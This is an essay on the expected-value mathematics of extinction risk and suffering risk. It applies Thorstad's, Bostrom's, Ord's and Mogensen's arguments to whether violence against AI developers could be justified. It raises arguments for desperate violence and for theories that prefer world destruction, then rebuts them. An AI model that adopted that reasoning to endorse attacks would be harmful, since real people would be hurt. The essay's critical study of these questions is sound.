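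Let V be the value of a future in which humanity survives, and let extinction have a value of zero. A rise in extinction risk from 98% to 99% lowers the expected value of the future from 0.02V to 0.01V, a loss of 0.01V. A rise from 50% to 51% lowers it from 0.50V to 0.49V, which is the same loss. But the first rise halves humanity's chance of survival, while the second cuts it by a fiftieth.

The absolute loss is the right measure for choosing between actions. Suppose a government can pay either for a programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point or for vaccines that will save a known number of lives. If it chooses the vaccines, it gives up 0.01V, whether the risk started at 98% or 50%. An optimist and a pessimist who agree about V should therefore be willing to pay the same for the programme.

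The relative loss matters for plans that pay off only if humanity survives. If a forester plants oaks for people who will live 200 years from now, the expected benefit halves when the chance of survival falls from 2% to 1%, but hardly changes when the chance falls from 50% to 49%.

Miller's example, in which violence raises the probability of extinction from 98% to 99%, assumes that violence would destroy half of humanity's remaining chance of survival. Miller uses these figures as an illustration and does not argue that violence would do exactly this much harm. If violence destroyed a tenth of that 2% chance, it would lower the probability of survival by only 0.2 percentage points. The same proportional loss could be larger in percentage points if extinction were less likely. With a 50% chance of survival, for example, losing a tenth of it would lower the probability by 5 points.

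### Bostrom's 10^16 lives

Whether 0.01V is a catastrophe depends on V. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused. Counting future people makes the loss far larger.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) puts the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10^16 human lives. He assumes Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about 100 years, that makes 10^9 × 10^9 / 100, or 10^16, lives. He calls this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

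If 10^16 future lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10^14 lives, more than 12,000 times the number of people alive today. In Bostrom's own example, lowering the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives (10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8).

These figures depend on the moral assumption that a life which never begins is a loss comparable to a death. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who will never exist would go back to the figure of 80 million. The figures also depend on a forecast, because Bostrom multiplies the change in risk by a billion years of human life, as if humanity would almost certainly last that long once it had escaped the present danger.

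*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts by the philosopher David Thorstad, opens with Bostrom's calculation and disputes this forecast. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* explains that an action cannot add more to humanity's chance of lasting a billion years than the total chance humanity has afterward. To gain one percentage point, humanity must end up with at least a 1% chance of surviving ten million centuries in a row. If the risk of extinction is a constant r per century, (1 − r)^10,000,000 must be at least 0.01, so r can be no higher than about one in two million.

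That is a very low risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures Thorstad (2023) cites in *High risk, low reward*, estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes alone at one in 10,000 over the next century, and the total risk this century at one in six.

### If every century is equally dangerous

*High risk, low reward* takes the objection further with a simple model that Thorstad credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

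v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. With a 0.1% risk it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything that may follow, which adds up to v/r. The action therefore gains

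fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because halving a higher risk removes more percentage points, but the people it saves can expect a shorter future. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only v, one extra century of human life.

In the same model, one more percentage point of risk this century reduces expected value by 0.01 × v/r. When r is 98%, the loss is about 0.0102v. If a billion people live for a century each, as Bostrom assumes, v is a billion lives and the loss is about ten million. That is one ten-millionth of 10^14, though most people would still call ten million deaths a catastrophe. When r is 20%, the loss is 0.05v, about five times as much. So if every century is equally dangerous, the pessimist has less reason than the optimist to worry about an extra point of risk.

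Thorstad tests whether reducing extinction risk would still have enormous value under more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, the hundredth century is worth 10,000 times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 49,950v if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5v if it is 20%. If every century instead has the same value and the risk is 20%, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever would gain only five ninths of v. The gains are small at 20% risk because humanity would probably not survive to reach most of a long future.

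### A time of perils

People who fear superintelligence usually expect one very dangerous period, after which humanity will be either extinct or much safer. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Suppose the danger lasts only for this century and the risk then falls to q per century. Getting through this century is then worth v + v(1 − q)/q, or v/q, so each percentage point cut from this century's risk is worth 0.01 × v/q. If q is 1%, a point is worth one century of human life, and if q is 0.01%, it is worth a hundred centuries. A point would be worth 10^14 lives again only if q were about one in ten million.

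The dangerous period also has to be short. Thorstad considers a 20% risk per century that later falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, but only 0.4v if it lasts twenty, because humanity will then probably die out later in the dangerous period anyway. He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today and might do better to enjoy the time left.

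Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they do not explain how this would lower the risk enough. For example, if a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone, it would have only twenty times as many people to protect. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

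Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the greatest dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that each country would rather let others pay to protect the world. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* defends the general idea, arguing that richer and smarter people will put more and more resources into not dying. The commenter also thinks Thorstad's model makes fairly strong assumptions about how much it will ultimately cost to reduce the risk.

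Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks. If AI is the main danger, people who survive its arrival may well be safer afterwards. How much safer depends on how they survived. If governments banned superintelligence, but the chance of someone breaking the ban kept the risk at 5% per century, reducing the probability of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 0.2v. If a superintelligence protected people and kept the risk at one in ten million per century, the same reduction would be worth 100,000v.

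Such a future can dominate the calculation even if nobody is sure it will happen. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *X-risk agnosticism* that we should divide our confidence among several models, including one with a time of perils. In a passage quoted in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, he adds that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. For example, if a one-percentage-point change in extinction probability has a 1% chance of being worth 10^14 lives and is otherwise worth 10^7, its expected value is about 10^12 lives.

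Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and Thorstad cannot refute him by using his model to show that a safe future is merely unlikely. But more than 99.99% of that average comes from a scenario given a 1% probability that no track record supports. If the right probability were one in a million, the average would be about 110 million lives. Thorstad objects to relying on small probabilities that nobody has supported with much evidence. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to risks that change over time and to actions whose effects last for different periods. This makes it easier to see how much the answer depends on each assumption, but anyone using the model still has to supply the probabilities.

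Miller's claim that the loss would be catastrophic does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Raising the probability of extinction by one percentage point means an expected loss of tens of millions of lives if we count only people alive today, and about ten million in Thorstad's simple model with Bostrom's population. The time of perils matters for the much stronger claim that the loss is astronomical.

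### Nothing to lose

Some people think that anyone who is nearly certain AI will cause extinction should accept any desperate measure, including violence, just as a patient with weeks to live may reasonably try an untested drug. *You can't trust violence*, a 2026 essay written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, observes that this argument tends to come from critics taunting people who worry about extinction. Its author shares that worry and condemns the attack.

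If extinction were certain whatever anyone did, a desperate measure couldn't make things worse, but it couldn't help either. To justify one, someone has to believe that it might work although everything else will fail. Even if the risk of extinction is 98%, there is still a 2% chance of survival that could be lost.

Consider a gamble, without specifying what it is. If it succeeds, the chance of survival rises from 2% to 6%, and if it fails, the chance falls to 1%. If the gamble succeeds with probability s, the overall chance of survival in per cent is

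6s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 5s.

This is better than 2% only if s is above 20%. Someone who puts s at 30% expects the gamble to raise the chance of survival to 2.5% and goes ahead. If s is really 5%, the gamble lowers the chance to 1.25%, a drop of more than a third. If s is zero, the gamble cuts the chance in half.

Raising the chance of survival above 2% isn't enough to justify the gamble if another option would raise it further. If peaceful political work could raise it to 3%, the gamble would need a success rate above 40% to be the better choice. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* similarly distinguishes the claim that individual violence does not help at all from the claim that it helps less than peaceful action, and either claim is enough to reject such violence.

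The result depends on s, which the person who wants to act usually has to guess. A patient can ask a doctor who has seen other cases, but nobody has a record of attempts to save the world from superintelligence. A desperate person also has a strong motive to believe that the plan will work, and may not think of how it could backfire.

A further problem arises when many people make their own guesses. Suppose the true chance of success is 5%, and a hundred people consider the gamble independently. Most guess correctly that the chance is far below 20%, but three put it at 30%. Those three go ahead, and the result affects everyone else. The people who act are therefore likely to be those who most overestimate their chances. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A good way to guard against it is to take seriously the fact that most other people with the same fears and information have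 decided against acting.

Yudkowsky makes the point about success with a deliberately absurd example. He asks how sure parents would have to be that their child had terminal cancer before they started killing puppies. Their certainty doesn't matter, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. One commenter replied that this misses how an attacker thinks, because the attacker probably believes that a well-known executive has some influence on the race and that removing him would gain time. But this is a claim about s, and Yudkowsky answers that other people and companies would carry on the work.

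Some indirect evidence comes from outside AI. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes a 2021 review by Orazani and colleagues of laboratory experiments in which people read about protests. Reading about nonviolent protests increased support for the cause by 0.25 standard deviations, while reading about violent ones had an effect of −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A third commenter objects that such experiments ignore the effects of intimidation and that researchers may be reluctant to publish findings in favour of violence. These criticisms are fair, but they are not evidence that violence would stop AI.

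The estimate of doom is also a guess. Suppose someone is 90% confident that humanity has a 2% chance of survival, but allows a 10% chance that the pessimists are wrong and the figure is 50%. The overall chance of survival is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%. A desperate measure that failed and halved this chance would lower it by 3.4 percentage points, 2.5 of which would come from the case in which the pessimists were wrong. The measure would therefore do the most harm to people in futures where it wasn't needed.

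Many people would refuse to kill an innocent person whatever these calculations showed, and expected-value reasoning does not prove them wrong. But even for someone who judges actions only by their results, near-certain extinction would not make every action worth trying.

The calculations also leave out outcomes worse than extinction. They give extinction a value of zero, even if an AI that outlived humanity created suffering minds, and they count every future in which humanity survives as good. An action that raised the chance of survival by one percentage point would therefore count as a gain of 0.01V, even if all the people it saved lived in torment.

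## Weighing extinction against vast suffering

If a good future is worth V and extinction is worth 0, one more percentage point of extinction risk lowers expected value by 0.01V only if every future in which humanity survives is good. Accounting for Miller's other warning requires a third kind of outcome, a future of vast suffering, worth −D.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose conflict makes extinction more likely by e and vast suffering more likely by s, both at the expense of good futures. A good future that gives way to extinction is a loss of V. One that gives way to vast suffering is a loss of V + D, because the good disappears and the suffering takes its place. The expected loss is therefore

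eV + s(V + D).

The part due to suffering is the larger if s(V + D) > eV, which is the same as

D > (e/s − 1)V.

If e is one percentage point and s is a thousandth of that, D must be more than 999 times V. If s is a tenth of e, D only has to be more than nine times V. The thousandth is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable estimate of s.

Someone who thinks a future of vast suffering is as bad as a good future is good has D = V. If s is a thousandth of e, the suffering part is 0.00001 × 2V, or 0.00002V, which is a five-hundredth of the extinction part. That person could ignore vast suffering and reach nearly the same judgment about violence.

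Setting extinction at zero leaves out the deaths of everyone now alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that these deaths would be a vast harm even if creating happy people has no value. On that view, V covers only the people alive today. But many people who see no value in creating happy lives still think it terrible to create miserable ones. Eight trillion lifetimes of torment would involve a thousand times as many people as extinction would kill, so people who hold this view could pass the break-even ratio without giving a moment of pain more weight than a moment of pleasure.

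### How bad the bad future could be

D depends on how many minds suffer, how intensely, and how much weight their suffering deserves. Suppose ten times as many minds suffer as would have been happy, each suffers ten times as intensely as a happy mind would have enjoyed life, and suffering deserves ten times the weight of happiness. D is then 1,000 times V, just above the break-even ratio. But the worst outcomes are probably the least likely, so anyone who assumes a larger D should usually assume a smaller s.

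Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because an injury can instantly end an animal's chance of having offspring, while no single meal could do it as much good. For this kind of reason, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think the difference may be large in evolved animals. They add that the same pressure would not apply to designed minds. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI and the long-term future, has similarly argued that pleasure and pain may take the same resources to produce in designed minds. If so, the most happiness a civilisation could create with its computers would be about equal to the most suffering it could create with them.

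Nobody has built such minds, so this is a guess about the limits of experience. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also acknowledge that minds designed to suffer might suffer especially intensely, and that many people give more than proportional weight to worse suffering. D might therefore still be well above V even if the resources were equal.

### Giving suffering more weight

Most people think it wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony, but few think anyone has a duty to have a happy one. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who argues for giving priority to extreme suffering, sees this as a sign that misery and happiness do not simply mirror each other. Gloor describes a view he calls tranquilism, on which an experience is a problem only if the person having it wants it to change, so a calm, contented person has nothing to gain from ecstasy.

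Such views come in different strengths. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, distinguishes four versions of negative utilitarianism, which judges acts by how far they reduce suffering:

- On the absolute version, only suffering counts.
- On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering at all.
- On the lexical threshold version, happiness can outweigh minor suffering, but there is some amount of suffering that it can never outweigh.
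- On the weak version, happiness can outweigh any suffering, but it takes more happiness than it would if the two had equal weight.

The formula has a break-even ratio only under the weak version. Under the other three versions, even the smallest increase in the chance of vast suffering outweighs any increase in the chance of losing a good future.

Ord rejects all four versions. He imagines a joyful utopia that is about to decline into a world whose only pleasures are piped music and potatoes. If nobody suffers in either world, the absolute version gives no reason to prevent the decline. The lexical version does, but if one person in the utopia would prick her thumb on a rose thorn, it would require allowing the decline to spare her that pain.

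His main objection to the weak version is that it can imply that a choice is morally bad even when it is better for everyone. Suppose each person wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, as someone might when training hard for a race. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the total is 10 − 15 = −5, so the training is morally bad on this view even though everyone is better off by their own judgment.

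This is a good objection to overruling people's choices about their own lives, but it applies less well to an s-risk. A runner gets both the pain and the pleasure, whereas minds in torment get none of the happiness that others enjoy. Someone could accept every trade of pain for pleasure within one life and still object to such trades between lives. The philosopher Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired negative utilitarianism, wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when different people feel them. But as Ord explains, Popper proposed reducing suffering only as one of three practical principles for public policy.

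Ord also doubts that the weak version makes sense, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. In a short video, Benthamite suggests one. It compares the happiest brain that could be made from a fixed number of particles, whose happiness counts as one unit, with the most miserable brain that could be made from the same number. This gives a definite meaning to the claim that suffering counts double. But someone who gives pleasure and pain equal weight might agree with the claim if the miserable brain felt twice as bad as the happy brain felt good, so the disagreement about moral weight would remain.

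Philosophers also dispute how eccentric these views are. Ord writes that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* names several academics who have held it or something like it, including J. W. N. Watkins and Clark Wolf. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without telling readers about published work that challenges them. The view has had serious defenders, but that doesn't answer the objections raised by the thorn and runner examples.

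### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives the lexical threshold version from judgments that seem much more ordinary than horror at torture, even though the position itself may look extreme.

Mogensen assumes that some number of lives spent in unrelieved agony, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. A second assumption is that adding any number of happy lives to the world is bad overall if enough lives that are not worth living come with them, even if those lives are only slightly bad. Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent with one another, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

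The first judgment then extends to a single life. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, a million slightly bad ones, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones. That contradicts the first judgment, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

By the second judgment, adding a trillion blissful lives to the world would make it worse if enough slightly bad lives were added with them. Replacing all those slightly bad lives with a single tortured life would make it worse still. The same reasoning works for any number of blissful lives, so no amount of bliss can make up for one life of torture.

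Mogensen does not claim that we should accept this. We could avoid it by holding that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, or that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Giving up the assumption that we can rank all populations helps less, because it would still follow that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of bliss. One estimate Mogensen cites is that there will be 10^28 future people. If that is right and the number of tortured lives needed is ten billion, only one person in a billion billion would have to be tortured for the suffering to outweigh all the bliss.

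Ord argues against the threshold by imagining a long series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If every pain in the series is only finitely many times as bad as the next, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so a larger amount should outweigh agony. A defender of the threshold therefore has to claim that a barely noticeable increase in pain at some point makes it infinitely worse, or accept a similar jump elsewhere.

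Both arguments lead from premises most people believe to conclusions most people would rather not accept. Choosing between them means giving up a belief that seemed obvious, so it would be rash to be certain about either.

### Is survival good on average?

The size of D also affects whether survival is desirable. Suppose that of every 1,000 futures in which humanity survives, 999 are good and one contains vast suffering. Survival is then worth (999V − D)/1,000 on average, which is negative if D is more than 999 times V.

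This is the same ratio as in the first example. With these figures, anyone who thinks the suffering part of Miller's warning outweighs the extinction part would also have to conclude that extinction is better than survival on average. They could still regret the loss of a good future, but they would not regret a rise in extinction risk that made good and bad futures less likely in the same proportion, so Miller's two warnings would support opposite conclusions.

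Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that survival probably has positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by the welfare of sentient beings. They get no clear answer when they imagine today's world spread across space. If they weight animals by their number of neurons, happy humans make the total positive, but if they use the square root of that number, suffering wild animals make it negative. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human in the first calculation and a thousandth in the second.

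They find an argument about motives more convincing. Future people may share the values we would have after careful thought, or may care about things we are indifferent to, but they are unlikely to want the very things we consider bad. Even if most of them ignored the welfare of the minds that work for them, a few who deliberately created happiness could produce a great deal of it, because minds made to be happy would produce far more happiness per computer than working minds would produce suffering as a side effect.

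Much of this depends on how hard a good future is to achieve. If it requires freedom, friendship, knowledge and pleasure together, a civilisation could easily miss one of them and lose most of the value. Suffering may require only pain, so a careless civilisation might produce little of V and a good deal of D without any malice. The values that spread furthest may also favour growth over welfare. In a direct response to the essay, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues likewise describe how reducing extinction risk could do harm on average.

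Later generations might be able to call off the settlement of space if the future were turning out badly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option adds little value, because people wise and kind enough to use it would probably have settled space fairly well. The worst futures would be run by rulers or AI systems that wouldn't want to stop. In their model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option is worth only 0.07.

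They also suggest that pessimists could favour survival because something worse might take humanity's place. If another civilisation would replace an extinct humanity with probability p and cause x times as much harm, survival is the lesser evil only when px is above 1. Tomasik guesses there is a 10% chance that another species would settle space, so that species would have to cause more than ten times as much harm as humans for survival to be the lesser evil. The case for survival is much stronger if AI causes the extinction, since the AI would already be there, but only if it would cause more harm than people.

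The two sides disagree more about survival than about conflict. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that efforts to prevent extinction often promote peace and cooperation, and that the worst outcomes short of extinction probably involve war and arms races. A pessimist about the future can support the same peacemaking to reduce the risk of vast suffering.

The formula's three outcomes also leave out futures that are merely disappointing. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2025 that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter more than making survival more likely. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but surviving civilisations achieve on average only 10% of the good they could. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

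Conflict could therefore do a lot of damage without causing either extinction or vast suffering. If humanity has a 50% chance of survival, and a war reduces the average value of the surviving futures, V, by 2%, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02V, or 0.01V. One more percentage point of extinction risk would cause the same loss.

### When a theory prefers extinction

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism would make it right to destroy the world, since the dead do not suffer. Many philosophers regard this as reason enough to reject the theory. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has a similar problem. That theory would make it right to kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, even if the people killed were living in a paradise.

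Knutsson concludes that Smart's objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many common objections to it have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism. But the fact that both theories would justify mass murder in some circumstances does not make either acceptable. A reader who finds both results monstrous can reject the theories' shared assumption that only the total result of an act makes it right or wrong.

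Someone might also change the theory of what is bad. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) bases this theory on needs instead of the sum of suffering, partly to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint, because a person who finds a suffering-focused theory convincing may still be wrong. But it is hard to include this uncertainty in a calculation. Suppose someone is 90% confident that D equals V and 10% confident that D is 10,000 times V. If V has the same size on both theories, the average D is about 1,001 times V (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10,000), just above the break-even ratio. If instead D has the same size on both, V is either equal to D or a ten-thousandth of it, so the average V is about 0.9D and D is only about 1.1 times that average. The person's beliefs are the same in both cases, and neither theory gives a reason to use one scale rather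 than the other.

People who care mainly about suffering have a practical reason to cooperate with most people, who want humanity to survive. They are a small minority, and if they threatened what nearly everyone else values, they would lose any chance of influencing how others treat animals or digital minds. Knutsson notes that tactical reasons to compromise count against killing everyone on either theory. Gloor and Tomasik also reject catastrophes as a way to reduce suffering. People focused on suffering and people focused on survival can both support measures that make vast suffering less likely without making extinction more likely, such as training AI systems not to make cruel threats.

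This answer depends on circumstances, since someone who needed nobody's cooperation would have less reason to compromise. A constraint on harming people would still apply to them. Mogensen stresses that a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself settle what we ought to do. He discusses Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a happy city that depends on the misery of one child, and suggests that readers sympathise with the citizens who leave because the city is wronging the child. They need not believe that the child's pain outweighs everyone else's happiness. Similarly, a person could think an empty world better than one of vast suffering and still think it wrong to kill anyone to bring it about.

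### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The calculations so far rely on expected value, which gives strange results when the stakes can grow without limit. Suppose a dying woman has a ticket that guarantees her one more good year. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99% chance of ten good years, then for one with a 99% × 99% chance of a hundred, and so on. Each swap raises the expected number of years, because it multiplies the years by ten and makes success only slightly less likely. After a thousand swaps, she has about one chance in 23,000 of getting any more years.

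The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use an example of this kind to show that every response is uncomfortable. The ticket holder can accept every swap and almost certainly die. She can refuse one, but then she turns down ten times as many years because of a tiny drop in probability. Or she can prefer each new ticket to the last and still prefer the first to the final one, which makes her preferences circular.

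Accepting every swap is an example of what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain, modest benefit. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing that people who reject it face worse problems. For instance, they may have to let a choice depend on events in distant places and times that the choice cannot affect. This is a serious defence, but it assumes that we know the probabilities.

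The effect of conflict on the probability of vast suffering is harder to estimate, because people disagree about whether it would rise or fall. Suppose D, the loss from vast suffering, is a million times V, the loss from extinction, and conflict either raises the probability of vast suffering by one in 100,000 or lowers it by the same amount. Someone who is 51% confident that conflict raises it expects a net rise of (0.51 − 0.49)/100,000, or one in five million. The expected loss from suffering is then about 0.2V, twenty times the expected loss from one more percentage point of extinction risk.

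If this person's confidence falls by two percentage points, to 49%, the result of the same calculation reverses, and conflict becomes better than peace by about 0.19V. If D equaled V, the same change would alter the total loss by less than a ten-thousandth. The more weight someone gives to vast suffering, the more the conclusion depends on a judgment for which there is hardly any evidence.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. But if a thousand separate acts each raised a risk by one in two million, a person who ignored each of them would overlook a combined rise of about one in 2,000. Another response is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be, but then adding more victims to a terrible outcome would eventually make almost no difference. It seems safer to follow Thorstad and ask both how small a probability is and how much evidence supports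 it.

### When nobody knows the direction

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about distant effects. If a man delays a stranger for a minute, he may change when the stranger's child is conceived, and therefore which child is born. That child's descendants might include a tyrant, but they might equally include someone who stops one. He has no reason to expect one more than the other, so he can treat them as cancelling out.

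In the other kind, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides but no good way to weigh them. A war might put cruel people in control of AI, but it might also destroy the computers they would have used. Because these possibilities aren't symmetrical, treating them as equally likely would be as arbitrary as choosing 51% or 49%.

It might be more honest to give a range. Suppose the evidence allows that conflict could do anything from lowering the chance of vast suffering by one in 100,000 to raising it by two in 100,000, while making extinction one percentage point more likely. If D equals V, the total loss is between 0.00998V and 0.01004V, so conflict is worse than peace across the whole range. If D is a million times V, the result could be anything from a gain of about 10V to a loss of about 20V. Someone who prefers one option to another only when it is better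 across the whole range would then have no preference between conflict and peace.

Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues have more recently explored bracketing, a way to decide despite such ignorance. Roughly, people set aside the consequences they cannot judge to be good or bad on balance and choose by the rest. For an attack on AI developers, the rest would include people's deaths and injuries, and their colleagues' fear. These are good reasons against an attack even if no one can know its effect in a thousand years.

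The consequences that bracketing sets aside may be the largest, but their size is no reason to choose either option if nobody can tell whether they are good or bad. The result also depends on which consequences people think they can judge. Miller gives several reasons to think that violence would make extinction more likely, and a reader who finds them convincing would keep that effect in the calculation. A more sceptical reader would set it aside too, but would still consider the victims of the violence.

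Not knowing whether violence would make vast suffering more or less likely is no reason to support violence. Someone who wants to attack a data centre to prevent vast suffering needs to know whether the attack would raise or lower that risk. Someone who opposes the attack because of the same risk needs to know this too, but someone who opposes it because it would kill people does not.

### Rules that need no calculation

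A rule against killing or injuring people for a cause gives an answer without any estimate of e, s or D. *Terrorism is bad actually* treats the deontological reason for such a rule as obvious, namely that these acts are wrong in themselves, whatever good they might lead to. It also gives a social reason, that civilisation depends on people settling their conflicts with words.

A commenter on *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo* argues that private violence marks a person as someone who has stopped cooperating with everyone else, while filing a lawsuit does not. Another commenter objects that lawsuits also rely on force, because the state will make the loser pay. That is true, but the loser of a lawsuit gets a hearing under rules known beforehand, and the victim of a bomb does not.

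Plans to use force can do harm even if nobody carries them out. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* criticises the idea that a team with a safe, advanced AI should use it to forcibly shut down every other AI project, even if it can do so nonviolently. It argues that this idea damages the institutions that adopt it.

People can adopt a rule against violence for different reasons, and the reasons matter when the stakes seem enormous. Some expect the rule to produce better results than judging each case, because they know that angry or frightened people overestimate the good that violence will do. This is sensible, but Knutsson points out that a utilitarian who relies on such a rule still has to call an act right if it would have the best results, even if the rule forbids it.

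Others think the act itself is wrong but would make an exception to prevent a large enough disaster. Given Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving that many is worth ten million lives in expectation, which many people would consider enough to justify an exception. If people who hold this view count such speculative gains, the constraint against the act will hardly ever apply. They can avoid this by making exceptions only when they have strong evidence that the disaster is coming and that the act would prevent it. Someone who accepts no exceptions doesn't have this problem, but would have to let the disaster happen even if the evidence were overwhelming.

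These rules need not forbid all use of force. *You can't trust violence* condemns attacks on AI companies but treats a government's use of force to prevent everyone's death as about as legitimate as violence can be. The distinction between governments and everyone else is imperfect. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought a king who was breaking accepted limits on his power, and a government today might also act lawlessly. But someone who secretly attacks a researcher acts without the backing of any institution like Parliament, and nobody can hold him to any limits.

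Governments are also subject to the traditional ethics of war, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, requires force to be a last resort, and allows only as much harm as the military aim can justify. A government can follow the ban on targeting civilians without estimating anything about the far future. But it can't decide whether a strike on a data centre would be a last resort or do too much harm without estimating how dangerous the project is, what else might stop it, and how likely the strike is to start a larger war.
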